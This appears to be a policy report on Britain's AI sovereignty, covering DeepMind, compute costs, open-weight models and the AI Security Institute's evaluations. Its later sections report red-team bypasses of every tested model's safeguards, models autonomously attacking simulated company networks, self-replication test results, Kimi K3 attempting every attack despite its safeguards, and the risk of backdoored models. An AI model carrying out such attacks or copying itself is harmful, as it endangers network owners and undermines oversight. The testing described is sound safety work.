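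Export controls apply to goods, software and technology that leave the country, including by download. The British control lists in force in 2025 did not list the parameters of frontier models, though ministers could add them under the Export Control Act 2002. Ministers would then have to exclude the parameters from the general licence that lets exporters send most listed dual-use technology (civilian technology with military uses) to the United States. The Act also limits how far ministers can restrict ordinary scientific communication. Even a well-drafted control would not affect copies of a model already in American data centres.

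American law has much more power over the same laboratory. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the order Anthropic received in June 2026 applied even to foreign nationals living in the United States. If Google received a similar order, it might need a licence before British researchers in London could use a model they had helped to build. The two academics describe a dilemma for every state that does not "host" a frontier developer, but hosting one would not protect Britain from such an order.

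Parliament could pass a new law, even one nationalising DeepMind's British company. The state would then own some contracts and research and employ the staff who agreed to stay, but it would not own Google's chips or the copies of Gemini held abroad.

### What Google could move

If the British government pressed Google hard, the company could move its most important assets first, copying code and model parameters to California in hours if they are not there already. It could also assign the next large training run to a team in Mountain View. Nothing would be transferred from Britain, so neither the 2021 Act nor export controls would apply. The new headquarters would have to stay, but its presence in Britain would not give the government control over Google's models.

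People are much harder to move, because many researchers have families and homes in London and some would resign rather than relocate. Their reluctance to move is probably Britain's best protection against a sudden departure, but it is less effective against a slow one, since Google can hire elsewhere while the London team shrinks.

Some of those who resigned could start British companies, but their contracts may delay them. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some DeepMind staff in the UK had non-compete clauses lasting up to a year. California does not enforce such clauses, so British law currently gives Google more protection from new British competitors than California law would. Parliament could change that without a confrontation over national security.

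### How much influence location brings

The strongest argument for DeepMind's value to Britain is talent. AI Now cites a 2023 estimate that the UK had 7.2% of citations among the top 100 recent AI papers, but only 1.9% without DeepMind. By that measure, DeepMind accounted for nearly three-quarters of the UK's share.

The government has also obtained specific benefits. Under the December 2025 partnership, British scientists get priority access to several DeepMind tools, including AlphaGenome for analysing DNA and AlphaEvolve for designing algorithms. DeepMind agreed to open an automated laboratory in the UK in 2026 to search for new materials such as superconductors. It also agreed to share proprietary models, data and ideas with AISI for joint research (Isaac and Larter, 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*). Kahn notes that DeepMind's close work with AISI could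 raise doubts about how objectively the institute tests the company's models.

Britain's dealings with other American laboratories suggest that it could have got many of these things without DeepMind's headquarters. In *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back £100m UK AI biosecurity lab*, Koopman (2026) lists all three companies as backers of the same British project. Anthropic also gave AISI early access to its Mythos models, even though it is based in San Francisco. A capable testing institute and a friendly government seem to matter at least as much as where a laboratory has its headquarters.

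DeepMind's talent is also less secure than it was. Fortune (2026) reports figures from Zeki showing that DeepMind now adds about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who leaves, down from roughly twelve. Anthropic's ratio in 2025 was 22 to 1. Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The DeepMind figures cover the whole laboratory, so they don't show how many people left Britain.

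Tax revenue from DeepMind gives the government a reason to keep the company happy, but does not in itself give it influence over the company. Ministers may be slower to regulate DeepMind if they fear losing thousands of well-paid jobs.

Employment law gives staff in London some leverage. In May 2026, after the Pentagon deal, a group of them launched the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier laboratory. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through the conciliation service ACAS. The staff could still seek statutory recognition, but this compels an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, so it would not give them a veto over military contracts.

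Competition law gives the UK stronger leverage over Google, though this depends more on British customers than on British laboratories. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the regulator to impose rules on the company's conduct. It could have done so even if DeepMind had never existed. The decision covered AI summaries in search results but not the Gemini assistant.

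Personal ties are harder to assess. Hassabis is a Londoner who has advised the government on AI, and ministers can reach him easily. The Financial Times' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis emerges as early Anthropic investor* reveals that he also has a stake in one of Google's main rivals, so his connections extend beyond the company. But he no longer runs Gemini from day to day. When he proposed a standards body for frontier developers in 2026, he wanted it inside the US government, presumably because Washington can make American companies comply.

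AI Now argues that British governments also wasted the influence they had. They measured success by counting start-ups, unicorns and investment, without deciding what kind of AI industry the country needed. They rarely used stronger tools such as regulation, public stakes in companies or blocking takeovers, and they offered access to assets such as NHS data without using that access to influence what companies did. Frequent changes of direction made this worse. Between the 2010 election and late 2023, Britain had eleven growth plans or industrial strategies under nine business secretaries and seven chancellors.

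The criticism that the UK missed chances to bargain is persuasive. The government let the Japanese company SoftBank buy the chip designer Arm in 2016, but SoftBank made a binding promise to double Arm's British workforce within five years. Nobody seems to have asked Google for anything similar when it bought DeepMind in 2014. The government has since begun to take public stakes in AI companies, which partly addresses this criticism.

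AI Now's remedy is a less convincing response to the events of 2026. AI Now wants Britain to stop trying to win an "arms race" and to direct AI towards public benefits such as new drugs and climate action. That might produce a more useful industry, but British hospitals and companies would still need general-purpose models, and the US government could still restrict access to those models.

### The American laboratories in King's Cross

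OpenAI and Anthropic are both expanding near DeepMind. The technology news site 150sec reports that Anthropic plans a major expansion in King's Cross and that OpenAI has committed to London. DeepMind deserves some of the credit. Tantum Collins, a former DeepMind researcher who is starting a company in the area, told the Financial Times that the lab was "responsible for a lot of what we see around here today".

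These offices make Britain less dependent on Google's choices, because a researcher who leaves DeepMind can join another frontier laboratory without leaving London. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, went to Anthropic in June 2026. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who also worked on AlphaFold in London, joined the company too. But all three laboratories have American parent companies, and competition between them raises British salaries and may make it harder for a British start-up to hire.

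### What the DeepMind alumni are building

The Financial Times has reported that none of Hassabis's former lieutenants is building a British frontier model. "Lieutenant" is a loose word, so the table lists several prominent people who have left or are about to leave, whether or not they worked directly under him.

| Person | Destination | Main base | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman | Inflection AI, then Microsoft | United States | General-purpose models |
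| John Jumper | Anthropic | United States | General-purpose models |
| Oriol Vinyals | Discovery Loop | United States | AI for scientific discovery |
| David Silver | Ineffable Intelligence | London | Reinforcement learning |
| Simon Bouton | CuspAI (planned) | UK | AI for new materials |
| Tantum Collins | Unnamed start-up | London | Undisclosed |

Former DeepMind researchers who work on general-purpose models mostly do so for American companies. One exception is Arthur Mensch, who co-founded Mistral in Paris. DeepMind has evidently trained people who can start a model developer, but they have tended to do so outside Britain.

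Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis still leads, is based in London. Alphabet set it up in 2021 to discover drugs using methods developed from AlphaFold. It could become very valuable, but Alphabet controls it and its models are for biology and chemistry, so it doesn't change the finding.

Ineffable Intelligence is the hardest case. Silver became a director in January 2026, after leaving DeepMind, and the company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Fortune (2026) counts it among the "neolabs", a new generation of frontier AI companies founded largely by veterans of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It is a British company with frontier ambitions, and the state is one of its investors.

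Whether Ineffable is building a frontier model depends on the definition. Silver has argued for systems that learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human text. If that works, the result might be extremely capable without resembling Gemini or Claude, and a threshold based on training compute might miss it. But nothing public yet shows an Ineffable model performing near the leaders on general tests. Its funding is also small compared with theirs: $1.1 billion would have paid for about two months of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

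The Financial Times is therefore right about existing models, but its finding may not last if Silver's approach succeeds. The finding also covers only people from DeepMind. In June 2026 Cosine, a British company outside that group, announced plans for a "sovereign" frontier model called Lumen. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that BT, HSBC and BAE have signed up and that Cosine will train Lumen on Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer.

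## Could the UK build a frontier model of its own?

Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer on which Cosine plans to train Lumen, would need about eighteen months to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Five times as many operations, which is closer to what the leaders use, would take more than seven years. The UK therefore can't build a frontier model on its public machines. It could afford a big enough cluster, but that one project would cost several times what it has set aside for all British AI companies. The UK could build a capable open-weight model that trails the leaders, but people disagree about whether it should when Chinese companies give theirs away.

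### What a training run needs

Training a large model is one calculation spread over thousands of chips. Each chip works on part of the data or part of the model, and every few seconds the chips exchange results and update the parameters. They need a very fast network between them, and one faulty chip can delay the rest, so several small data centres are a poor substitute for one large one.

Woodward and Rogoyski call a cluster of 100,000 chips the working unit of frontier compute in 2026. They put its cost at $3 billion to $5 billion and its power supply at roughly 130 to 180 megawatts. These figures come partly from a consultancy, but the price of Isambard-AI suggests the cost estimate isn't inflated. Isambard-AI cost £225 million, according to insideHPC's *£225M HPE-NVIDIA ‘Isambard-AI’ Supercomputer Launched in UK* (2025), or about $55,000 per chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would cost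 $5.5 billion.

Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips and draws about 5 megawatts. A frontier cluster has about 18 times as many chips and needs 26 to 36 times as much power. Colossus 2, one of the largest clusters, belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and has about 550,000 chips, roughly 100 times as many as Isambard-AI.

Chips account for roughly half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a model, and research staff for another quarter to half. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single large training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if current trends continue. They also point out that the leading laboratories have built up know-how that money alone can't buy. Many people with that know-how live in London, but a British project would have to outbid their American employers.

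### How long Isambard-AI would take

The UK government says that public AI computing capacity grew from 2 exaFLOPS in 2024 to 21 in 2025. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations would take roughly 550 days on this capacity, about ten times the 55 days that the official figure implies, because of numerical precision and utilisation.

Chips work faster at lower precision, which means storing each number in fewer bits, but the results are rougher. Nvidia rates the type of chip in Isambard-AI at about 0.99 quadrillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. The rating rises to nearly four quadrillion with 8-bit numbers if the chip can also skip half of them because they are zero. At that higher rating, Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips total 21.6 exaFLOPS, so the government almost certainly used it for its figure. Developers seldom train large models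 with half the numbers set to zero. At 16 bits, Isambard-AI's peak speed is about 5.4 exaFLOPS.

Utilisation is the share of that peak which a real run achieves. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and 30% to 40% is a reasonable assumption for a large run. The calculation at 16 bits and 40% is:

- Speed: 5,448 chips × 9.89×10^14 operations a second × 0.4 = 2.2×10^18 operations a second
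- Time: 10^26 ÷ 2.2×10^18 = 4.6×10^7 seconds, or about 537 days

The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. The 8-bit rows leave out the trick of skipping zeros.

| Assumption | 10^26 operations | 5×10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 30% utilisation | 2.0 years | 9.8 years |
| 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 1.5 years | 7.4 years |
| 8-bit, 30% utilisation | 1.0 year | 4.9 years |
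| 8-bit, 40% utilisation | 0.7 years | 3.7 years |
| Government's 21 exaFLOPS, 100% utilisation | 55 days | 9 months |

Some developers now do much of their training at 8 bits, so a British team might manage the shorter times in the table. But every row assumes that one project has the whole machine and that nothing breaks. Isambard-AI is shared among researchers and start-ups, and a project with a tenth of it would need fifteen years to reach 10^26 operations at 16 bits and 40% utilisation.

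Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5×10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which came out in 2025. A cluster of 100,000 chips like Isambard-AI's could do that in about five months. It could do a run of 10^26 operations in a month, but the larger run is the fairer test of frontier ability.

Adding Dawn, Britain's other public AI machine, would barely change these results. Dawn has about 1,024 Intel chips in Cambridge, and combining them with the Nvidia chips in Bristol for one training run would be slow and awkward. Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that neither machine had gained any chips since July 2025.

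### What the public money would buy

The Sovereign AI Unit's £500 million is about $670 million at the exchange rate in Reuters' *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026). That is 13% to 22% of the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster. The £60 million that the Treasury added in October raises the share to 15% to 25%.

If the unit spent its original £500 million on one cluster, it could buy 13,000 to 22,000 chips at Woodward and Rogoyski's prices. That many chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in four to seven months, so the fund is large enough for a British company to pass California's threshold. A run of 5×10^26 would take about two to three years, by which time the leaders would be well ahead again. The unit would also have no money left for salaries, electricity or support for other companies.

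Renting is cheaper, because a developer pays only for the months it needs. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours at 16 bits and 40% utilisation. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, that run would cost about $175 million and the larger one about $880 million. Experiments and failed runs would add a lot to both figures. If the rented chips were in the United States, the project would depend on Washington, even though it was meant to reduce that dependence.

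UK Sovereign AI was set up to invest in multiple companies. It lists Callosum and Ineffable Intelligence among those it has backed, and expects some of its investments to fail. That is a sensible way to run a venture fund, but it leaves little of the £500 million for any one company.

The larger sums are in the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), which Keir Starmer's government published in June, weeks before Burnham replaced him. It describes £1.1 billion of public and private investment:

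- £750 million for a new AI supercomputer
- up to £150 million for a venture fund led by Playground Global, an American investor
- £120 million for research, prototypes and testing
- £80 million for skills

These items already add up to £1.1 billion, so the Sovereign AI Unit's money appears to be separate. But the supercomputer is probably part of the £2 billion for public computing to 2030 that ministers promised in the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap*, so adding the two would count it twice. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* explains that this supercomputer is a different machine from the £750 million national supercomputer planned for Edinburgh.

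The new AI supercomputer is due in 2030, and the government did not design it around a frontier training run. Of the £750 million, £400 million will go on specialised chips. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* says £150 million of this is an advance commitment to buy novel chips from start-ups and British firms. Those chips are for inference, which needs less communication between chips than training. At most £350 million remains for conventional chips, the network and everything else.

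This makes sense as industrial policy, since a young chip company needs a first large customer. Firms such as Fractile and OLIX, which Cavanaugh and Singer name as promising British infrastructure companies, could also give Britain something other countries want. A machine that is good at inference would also be useful for running a model somebody else had trained.

The government wants 420 exaFLOPS of public AI computing by 2030, twenty times the 2025 level. If it measures this in the same way, the target is equivalent to about 106,000 of Isambard-AI's chips. That is about as much compute as a frontier developer puts into one cluster in 2026, and the UK's would be spread over several shared machines. If the leaders' clusters only doubled in size each year, they would be sixteen times their 2026 size by 2030.

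*'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026) reports that British technology executives have called on the government to commit over £20 billion to sovereign AI infrastructure. That would buy between five and nine clusters of 100,000 chips, and it is about 0.7% of one year's GDP, so a serious attempt is affordable for a country of Britain's size. Sustaining it would be harder, because the spending would have to grow every year to keep up, and a government would have to defend it through elections and probably some expensive failures.

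### Private data centres and electricity

Private companies have promised far more than the state. The government counts £68 billion of investment pledged since January 2025. It has also named five AI Growth Zones, in Oxfordshire, South Wales, North Wales, the North East of England and Lanarkshire, where it offers data-centre developers faster planning and help with power.

The best-known private project is Stargate UK, which OpenAI, Nvidia and the British company Nscale announced in September 2025. It was to start with up to 8,000 Nvidia chips, with room to grow to 31,000. That would have been nearly six times as many as Isambard-AI has, but less than a third of a 100,000-chip cluster. OpenAI intended to use the chips to run its own models for British customers, so a British competitor could not have used them.

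Pledges are also a poor guide to what gets built. Cavanaugh and Singer wrote in July 2026 that 80% of the UK's working data-centre capacity was still in London, and that the thousands of jobs and billions of pounds promised to the North East had not arrived. They blame long waits for grid connections and note that industrial electricity costs three times as much in Britain as in the United States.

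Delays in connecting to the grid matter more than the price of electricity. A 150-megawatt cluster running all year uses about 1.3 terawatt-hours, which would cost about $105 million at an assumed American price of 8 cents a kilowatt-hour and $315 million at three times that price. The hardware for a $4 billion cluster that lasts four years costs $1 billion a year, so the extra $210 million for electricity would equal about a fifth of the annual hardware cost. A determined government could subsidise that, but a subsidy wouldn't provide a missing grid connection, and chips bought today will be obsolete long before a fifteen-year wait is over.

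But powering one more cluster is easier than clearing the whole queue. Ministers could give a single national project priority for 150 megawatts, which is partly what the Growth Zones are for. A gigawatt site like those the leading companies are now building would be much harder to power. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of such a site at nearly $40 billion.

### The smaller aim

The UK could use Isambard-AI to train a model that is behind the frontier. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about 2.8 million chip-hours on a comparable Nvidia chip. Isambard-AI provides that many chip-hours in three weeks. The whole machine could do about 1.7×10^25 operations in three months, close to Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4, the best model of 2023.

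Woodward and Rogoyski write that a determined state "can always build last year's model". They cite research finding that, as methods improve, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A model that took 10^26 operations to train in late 2025 should therefore take about an eighth as many in late 2027, which Isambard-AI could do in a little over two months. This estimate generously assumes that the British team knows the best methods.

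Cosine has the most advanced private plan, for a model called Lumen Sovereign. Constantin reports that Lloyds, NatWest, Babcock, the London Stock Exchange Group, PwC, Thales UK, Leonardo UK and Telefónica Tech have joined BT, HSBC and BAE in supporting it. Each signed a memorandum of understanding to help shape the model. Such memoranda usually don't commit the signatories to buy anything, and the British arms of French, Italian and Spanish companies are slightly odd backers for a project about national control. Still, the support suggests some demand, because banks and defence companies are the customers most likely to pay extra for a model that no foreign government can withdraw.

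Lumen was still only a plan when Cosine announced it in June 2026. Cosine calls it a frontier model, but that is unlikely if all the training is done on Isambard-AI. Even with a quarter of the machine for a year, Cosine would get about 1.7×10^25 operations, a sixth of the Californian threshold. It could do better by starting from an existing open-weight model, but much of Lumen's ability would then come from the original developer's work. Cosine could settle the question by releasing Lumen for outsiders to test.

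The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has proposed a public alternative. In November 2026 its security centre, CETaS, published a roadmap that schedules a first build for late 2027. The new AI supercomputer is due at least two years after that, so the first version would have to use Isambard-AI, rented chips or a machine that nobody has yet ordered. Lumen and the Turing's model could easily end up needing the same 5,448 chips in Isambard-AI.

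The Turing's proposal already had some official encouragement. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister and cabinet, wrote to Narayan in July and published the letter in October. Koopman reports that the council asked ministers to map the country's AI infrastructure and put one official in charge of coordinating investment decisions. It also wanted trials of British models in public services, including healthcare and national security, with time on national supercomputers set aside for them.

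The Council advised ministers only to consider the Turing's open-source model. Its idea of sovereignty doesn't require a British frontier model. According to EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan*, the Council defines sovereignty as enough influence over AI to meet national goals and stay resilient under pressure. It would have the UK develop selected capabilities at home and keep trusted access to the leading models. This is sound advice, but it leaves ministers the hard part of deciding which capabilities to develop.

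### Why not use a Chinese model?

One objection to a British open-weight model is that better ones are already free. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models. A British model that in late 2027 matched the best models of late 2025 would be two years behind, and few hospitals or companies would choose it for its quality.

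The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT* argues that the UK lacks the scale and capital for a frontier model and doesn't need one. It proposes a national open-source AI laboratory instead, to build the tools and services that make models useful. OpenUK, which represents the open-technology industry, similarly wants businesses to build on existing models and put their effort into new approaches, according to a report covered in Computer Weekly's *OpenUK calls for a UK version of the Linux Foundation*. The government has moved some way in this direction. In June, Narayan announced funded computing time for open-source developers, as Saran reported in *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* (2026).

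George Williamson, the head of the Turing, replies that the UK needs its own AI so that it doesn't depend on foreign systems that could be cut off, as Stan reports in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (2026). This is a strong argument against relying on American models that run on the developer's servers, but a weaker one against open-weight models, because nobody can switch off a copy already on a British computer.

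A foreign government can stop the release of later versions. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict future Chinese models, for example after someone used one to attack Chinese interests. Washington might also interfere. In July 2026 it was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. A country that relied on those releases could be left with an increasingly outdated fallback and no team at home that knew how to train a replacement. The two academics recommend keeping lawful copies of the best open models and enough chips to run them.

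The UK could run Kimi K3 on Isambard-AI now. At 8 bits, the model's parameters take up about 2.8 terabytes. Each Isambard-AI chip has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so one copy needs about 30 chips, or perhaps 40 with working space. The whole machine could run more than a hundred copies at once, each serving many users. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that secure national capacity for running such models would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, which is well within the Sovereign AI Unit's budget.

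Trust is the better reason to train a model from scratch. Downloading Kimi K3's parameters doesn't reveal what data Moonshot trained it on, and no test can rule out that a developer trained a model to behave badly in rare circumstances. James Drayson, who runs the British AI company Locai Labs, argues in OpenUK's report that businesses will build on a model only if its developer shows them what went into it. The risk of using a Chinese model is probably tolerable for customer service, but for intelligence analysis or the control of a power grid, officials may prefer a weaker model whose whole history they know.

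A cheaper option is to fine-tune an existing open-weight model, which means training it further on chosen data. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this costs single-digit millions of dollars per model, so the UK could make dozens of specialised versions for the price of one large training run. Fine-tuning gives public bodies models that suit British law or medicine, but it doesn't remove doubts about the original model. The remaining case for a fully British model is fairly narrow and doesn't require one at the frontier. Such a model could be used for sensitive work where a Chinese one can't, and building it would give the UK a team that could train a successor if developers stopped releasing open-weight models.

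## What does the AI Security Institute give the UK?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives British ministers their own evidence of what the best AI models can do, often before their public release. It seems to have more money and staff than its American counterpart, CAISI, with which it has published joint results. But no law lets AISI demand access to a model, so it can work on American models only as long as the developers and the US government allow it.

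On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He was citing a letter from AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors wrote that self-improvement without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months" because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. They also said they were highly uncertain. Without AISI, Burnham would have had to get such a judgement from Washington or from the developers, who have a commercial interest in it.

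### Money, staff and access to models

The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to Britain's public supercomputers. Its budget is about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Anthropic spent that much on compute every five days in 2025. The extra £120 million that the Treasury announced in October 2026 equals almost two years of the institute's current budget.

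AISI still describes itself as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), although an earlier settlement of £240 million came with a plan to make it an arm's-length body, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem*.

AISI pays less than private laboratories but has hired several of their senior people. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Keeping such people is harder. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was AISI's chief scientist in June 2026. He had left by October, when *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called him AISI's former chief scientist.

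AISI gets access to closed models by asking developers for it. By March 2026, it had access agreements with the major frontier developers and had tested more than 30 advanced models (DSIT, 2026). A developer lets AISI's staff use a model before release and sometimes tells them how it built the model. It may also switch off some safeguards (the filters and training that make a model refuse dangerous requests) so that testers can measure what the model can do.

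Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows why a company might agree to AISI testing. Anthropic said the model was too powerful for general release, a warning that was also good advertising. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, AISI's task was to find out whether Mythos really was a big advance in cyber ability. Confirmation from a government laboratory was probably worth more to Anthropic than its own claims.

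### What a test consists of

The AI Security Institute (AISI) first tests a model with large sets of questions and short tasks that a computer can mark. It then gives the model longer tasks, usually as an agent, meaning the model runs in software that lets it use tools and take many steps on its own. Specialists separately try to get past the model's safeguards. For some risks, AISI also compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI doesn't use every method in every field, and it keeps the details of high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse.

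The cyber tests are the best documented. The shorter ones have four levels of difficulty, from tasks for a technical person with no security training to tasks that usually need ten years' experience. AISI has run the same skill tests since 2023, so it can compare a new model directly with older ones.

The longer tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with deliberate weaknesses. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI normally gives each model ten attempts and records the average number of steps completed and the number of complete successes. It limits each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

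Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so its score shows the least it can do. In July 2026 AISI warned that cheap tests can make a model look safer than it is and that the most informative ones may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which put a full attempt at a similar simulated attack at about £65 in early 2026, but a well-funded attacker could afford far more computing time than £65 buys.

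### What AISI has found

The Trends Report of December 2025 was AISI's first public analysis of its results over time. It covered two years of research on more than 30 systems.

| Measure | Earlier models | 2025 models |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% |
| Success on software tasks that take a person over an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | 42% |
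| Length of cyber task that a model completes half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour |
| Success on self-replication tests | 5% (2023) | 60% |

The last row is less alarming than it sounds. AISI tests simplified versions of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, and it had seen no model try to copy itself unprompted.

AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each in biology and chemistry and had people with doctorates answer them. They scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models' biology score was about 60% higher than the experts', or roughly 61%, so the models still got about four in ten answers wrong. They were also good at helping with practical laboratory problems, but they struggled with some longer tasks, such as producing a complete DNA design without help.

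AISI found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested, but the expert effort required differed fortyfold between two models released six months apart. The report doesn't rank developers or models, so it is more useful for judging the pace of progress than for choosing a product.

AISI's cyber results went out of date quickly. No model could do any of AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It was also the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones, but it failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial system. In May, a newer version of Mythos completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new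 AISI tests* (2026).

In July, AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on The Last Ones. This table combines results from April to July 2026 for that range. A dash means no figure is available.

| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Full successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Chinese, open-weight) | 11 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (Chinese, open-weight) | 17 | 1 |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 |
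| Mythos Preview, May version | – | 6 |
| Leading American models, July | 28.5 | 6 to 7 |

Ten attempts is a small sample, so the rise from three successes to six doesn't prove much by itself. A model that succeeded 45% of the time would score exactly three in about one of every six sets of ten, and exactly six about as often. The average number of steps and Mythos's first success on Cooling Tower are stronger evidence that the newer version had improved.

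The networks were easier to attack than most real ones because they had no staff or software defending them, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once it was inside, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Kimi K3 did worse on a second test, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks involving real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. CAISI (2026) gives it 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model on cyber tasks. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. Kimi K3 often got part of the way through a task, but it never reached the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target. The best models did so in about 20 of the 41 tasks.

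The two institutes called these results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The model attempted every attack despite its safeguards. This failure matters more for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't add better safeguards to copies people already have.

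Kimi K3 did about as well on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about five months earlier. This fits the AI Security Institute's wider estimate that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. British ministers can therefore expect, from their own government's tests, that any capability that worries them in a closed model will appear in a freely downloadable one about half a year later.

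### What developers do with the results

Developers can ignore AISI's findings, but they have some reasons to act on them. Companies would rather fix a weakness before release than have it reported afterwards, and AISI gives them expert testing they would otherwise have to pay for.

There is fairly little public evidence that developers act on the AI Security Institute's findings. In an advertisement for a new director, where it has reason to present its work favourably, the institute (AISI) claims to have "driven concrete safety improvements with leading AI developers". Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. More specifically, OpenAI reported in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and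 that OpenAI had made changes in response to some of them.

British testers have caused at least one frontier developer to change its products. It is harder to find a developer that delayed a release or gave up a profitable feature because of AISI. Most of AISI's known influence is over safeguards, which companies can often improve without changing the underlying model.

### How AISI compares with CAISI

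CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency of the US Commerce Department. It was originally called the US AI Safety Institute, and under that name it worked with AISI on joint pre-release tests.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £66 million a year (about $89 million) | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 |
| People | More than 100 technical staff | No comparable figure |
| Power to demand a model | None | None of its own |
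| Access to closed models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements, with backing from Washington |

The two budgets are from different years. CAISI's has probably grown since 2024, but it would have to be about nine times its 2024 size to match AISI's. CAISI can also draw on the rest of NIST, so these figures may understate its resources.

CAISI can test Chinese models without AISI. In late 2025 it evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on cyber tasks, software engineering, science and mathematics. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American models.

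CAISI's main advantage over AISI is that it is part of the US Commerce Department, which also controls export licences, as Anthropic learned in June 2026. An American company that refuses to work with CAISI therefore has to consider what the rest of the department might do. The British government has no similar way to respond if the company refuses to work with AISI.

### The British testing industry

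Private firms also test AI systems, an industry the government calls AI assurance. Cavanaugh and Camilleri name Apollo Research and Faculty AI as British examples, and say the industry has created 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy.

Most of this industry can't have grown up around AISI and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, as they describe. The figure of 12,500 jobs comes from a government study of November 2024, when AISI was only a year old. The study counted 524 firms, but only 84 specialised in AI assurance. The others included large consultancies that sell many other services, so few of the 12,500 people are likely to be testing frontier models.

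The government has calculated that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. Reaching that from £1 billion in 2024 would require growth of about 65% a year, which seems optimistic. The support so far includes an £11 million innovation fund.

AISI's clearest contribution to these firms is Inspect, its free software for running tests. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. Inspect saves new firms money, and its wide use means that many testers learn British methods. But it is open-source, so the UK couldn't withhold it from anyone in a dispute.

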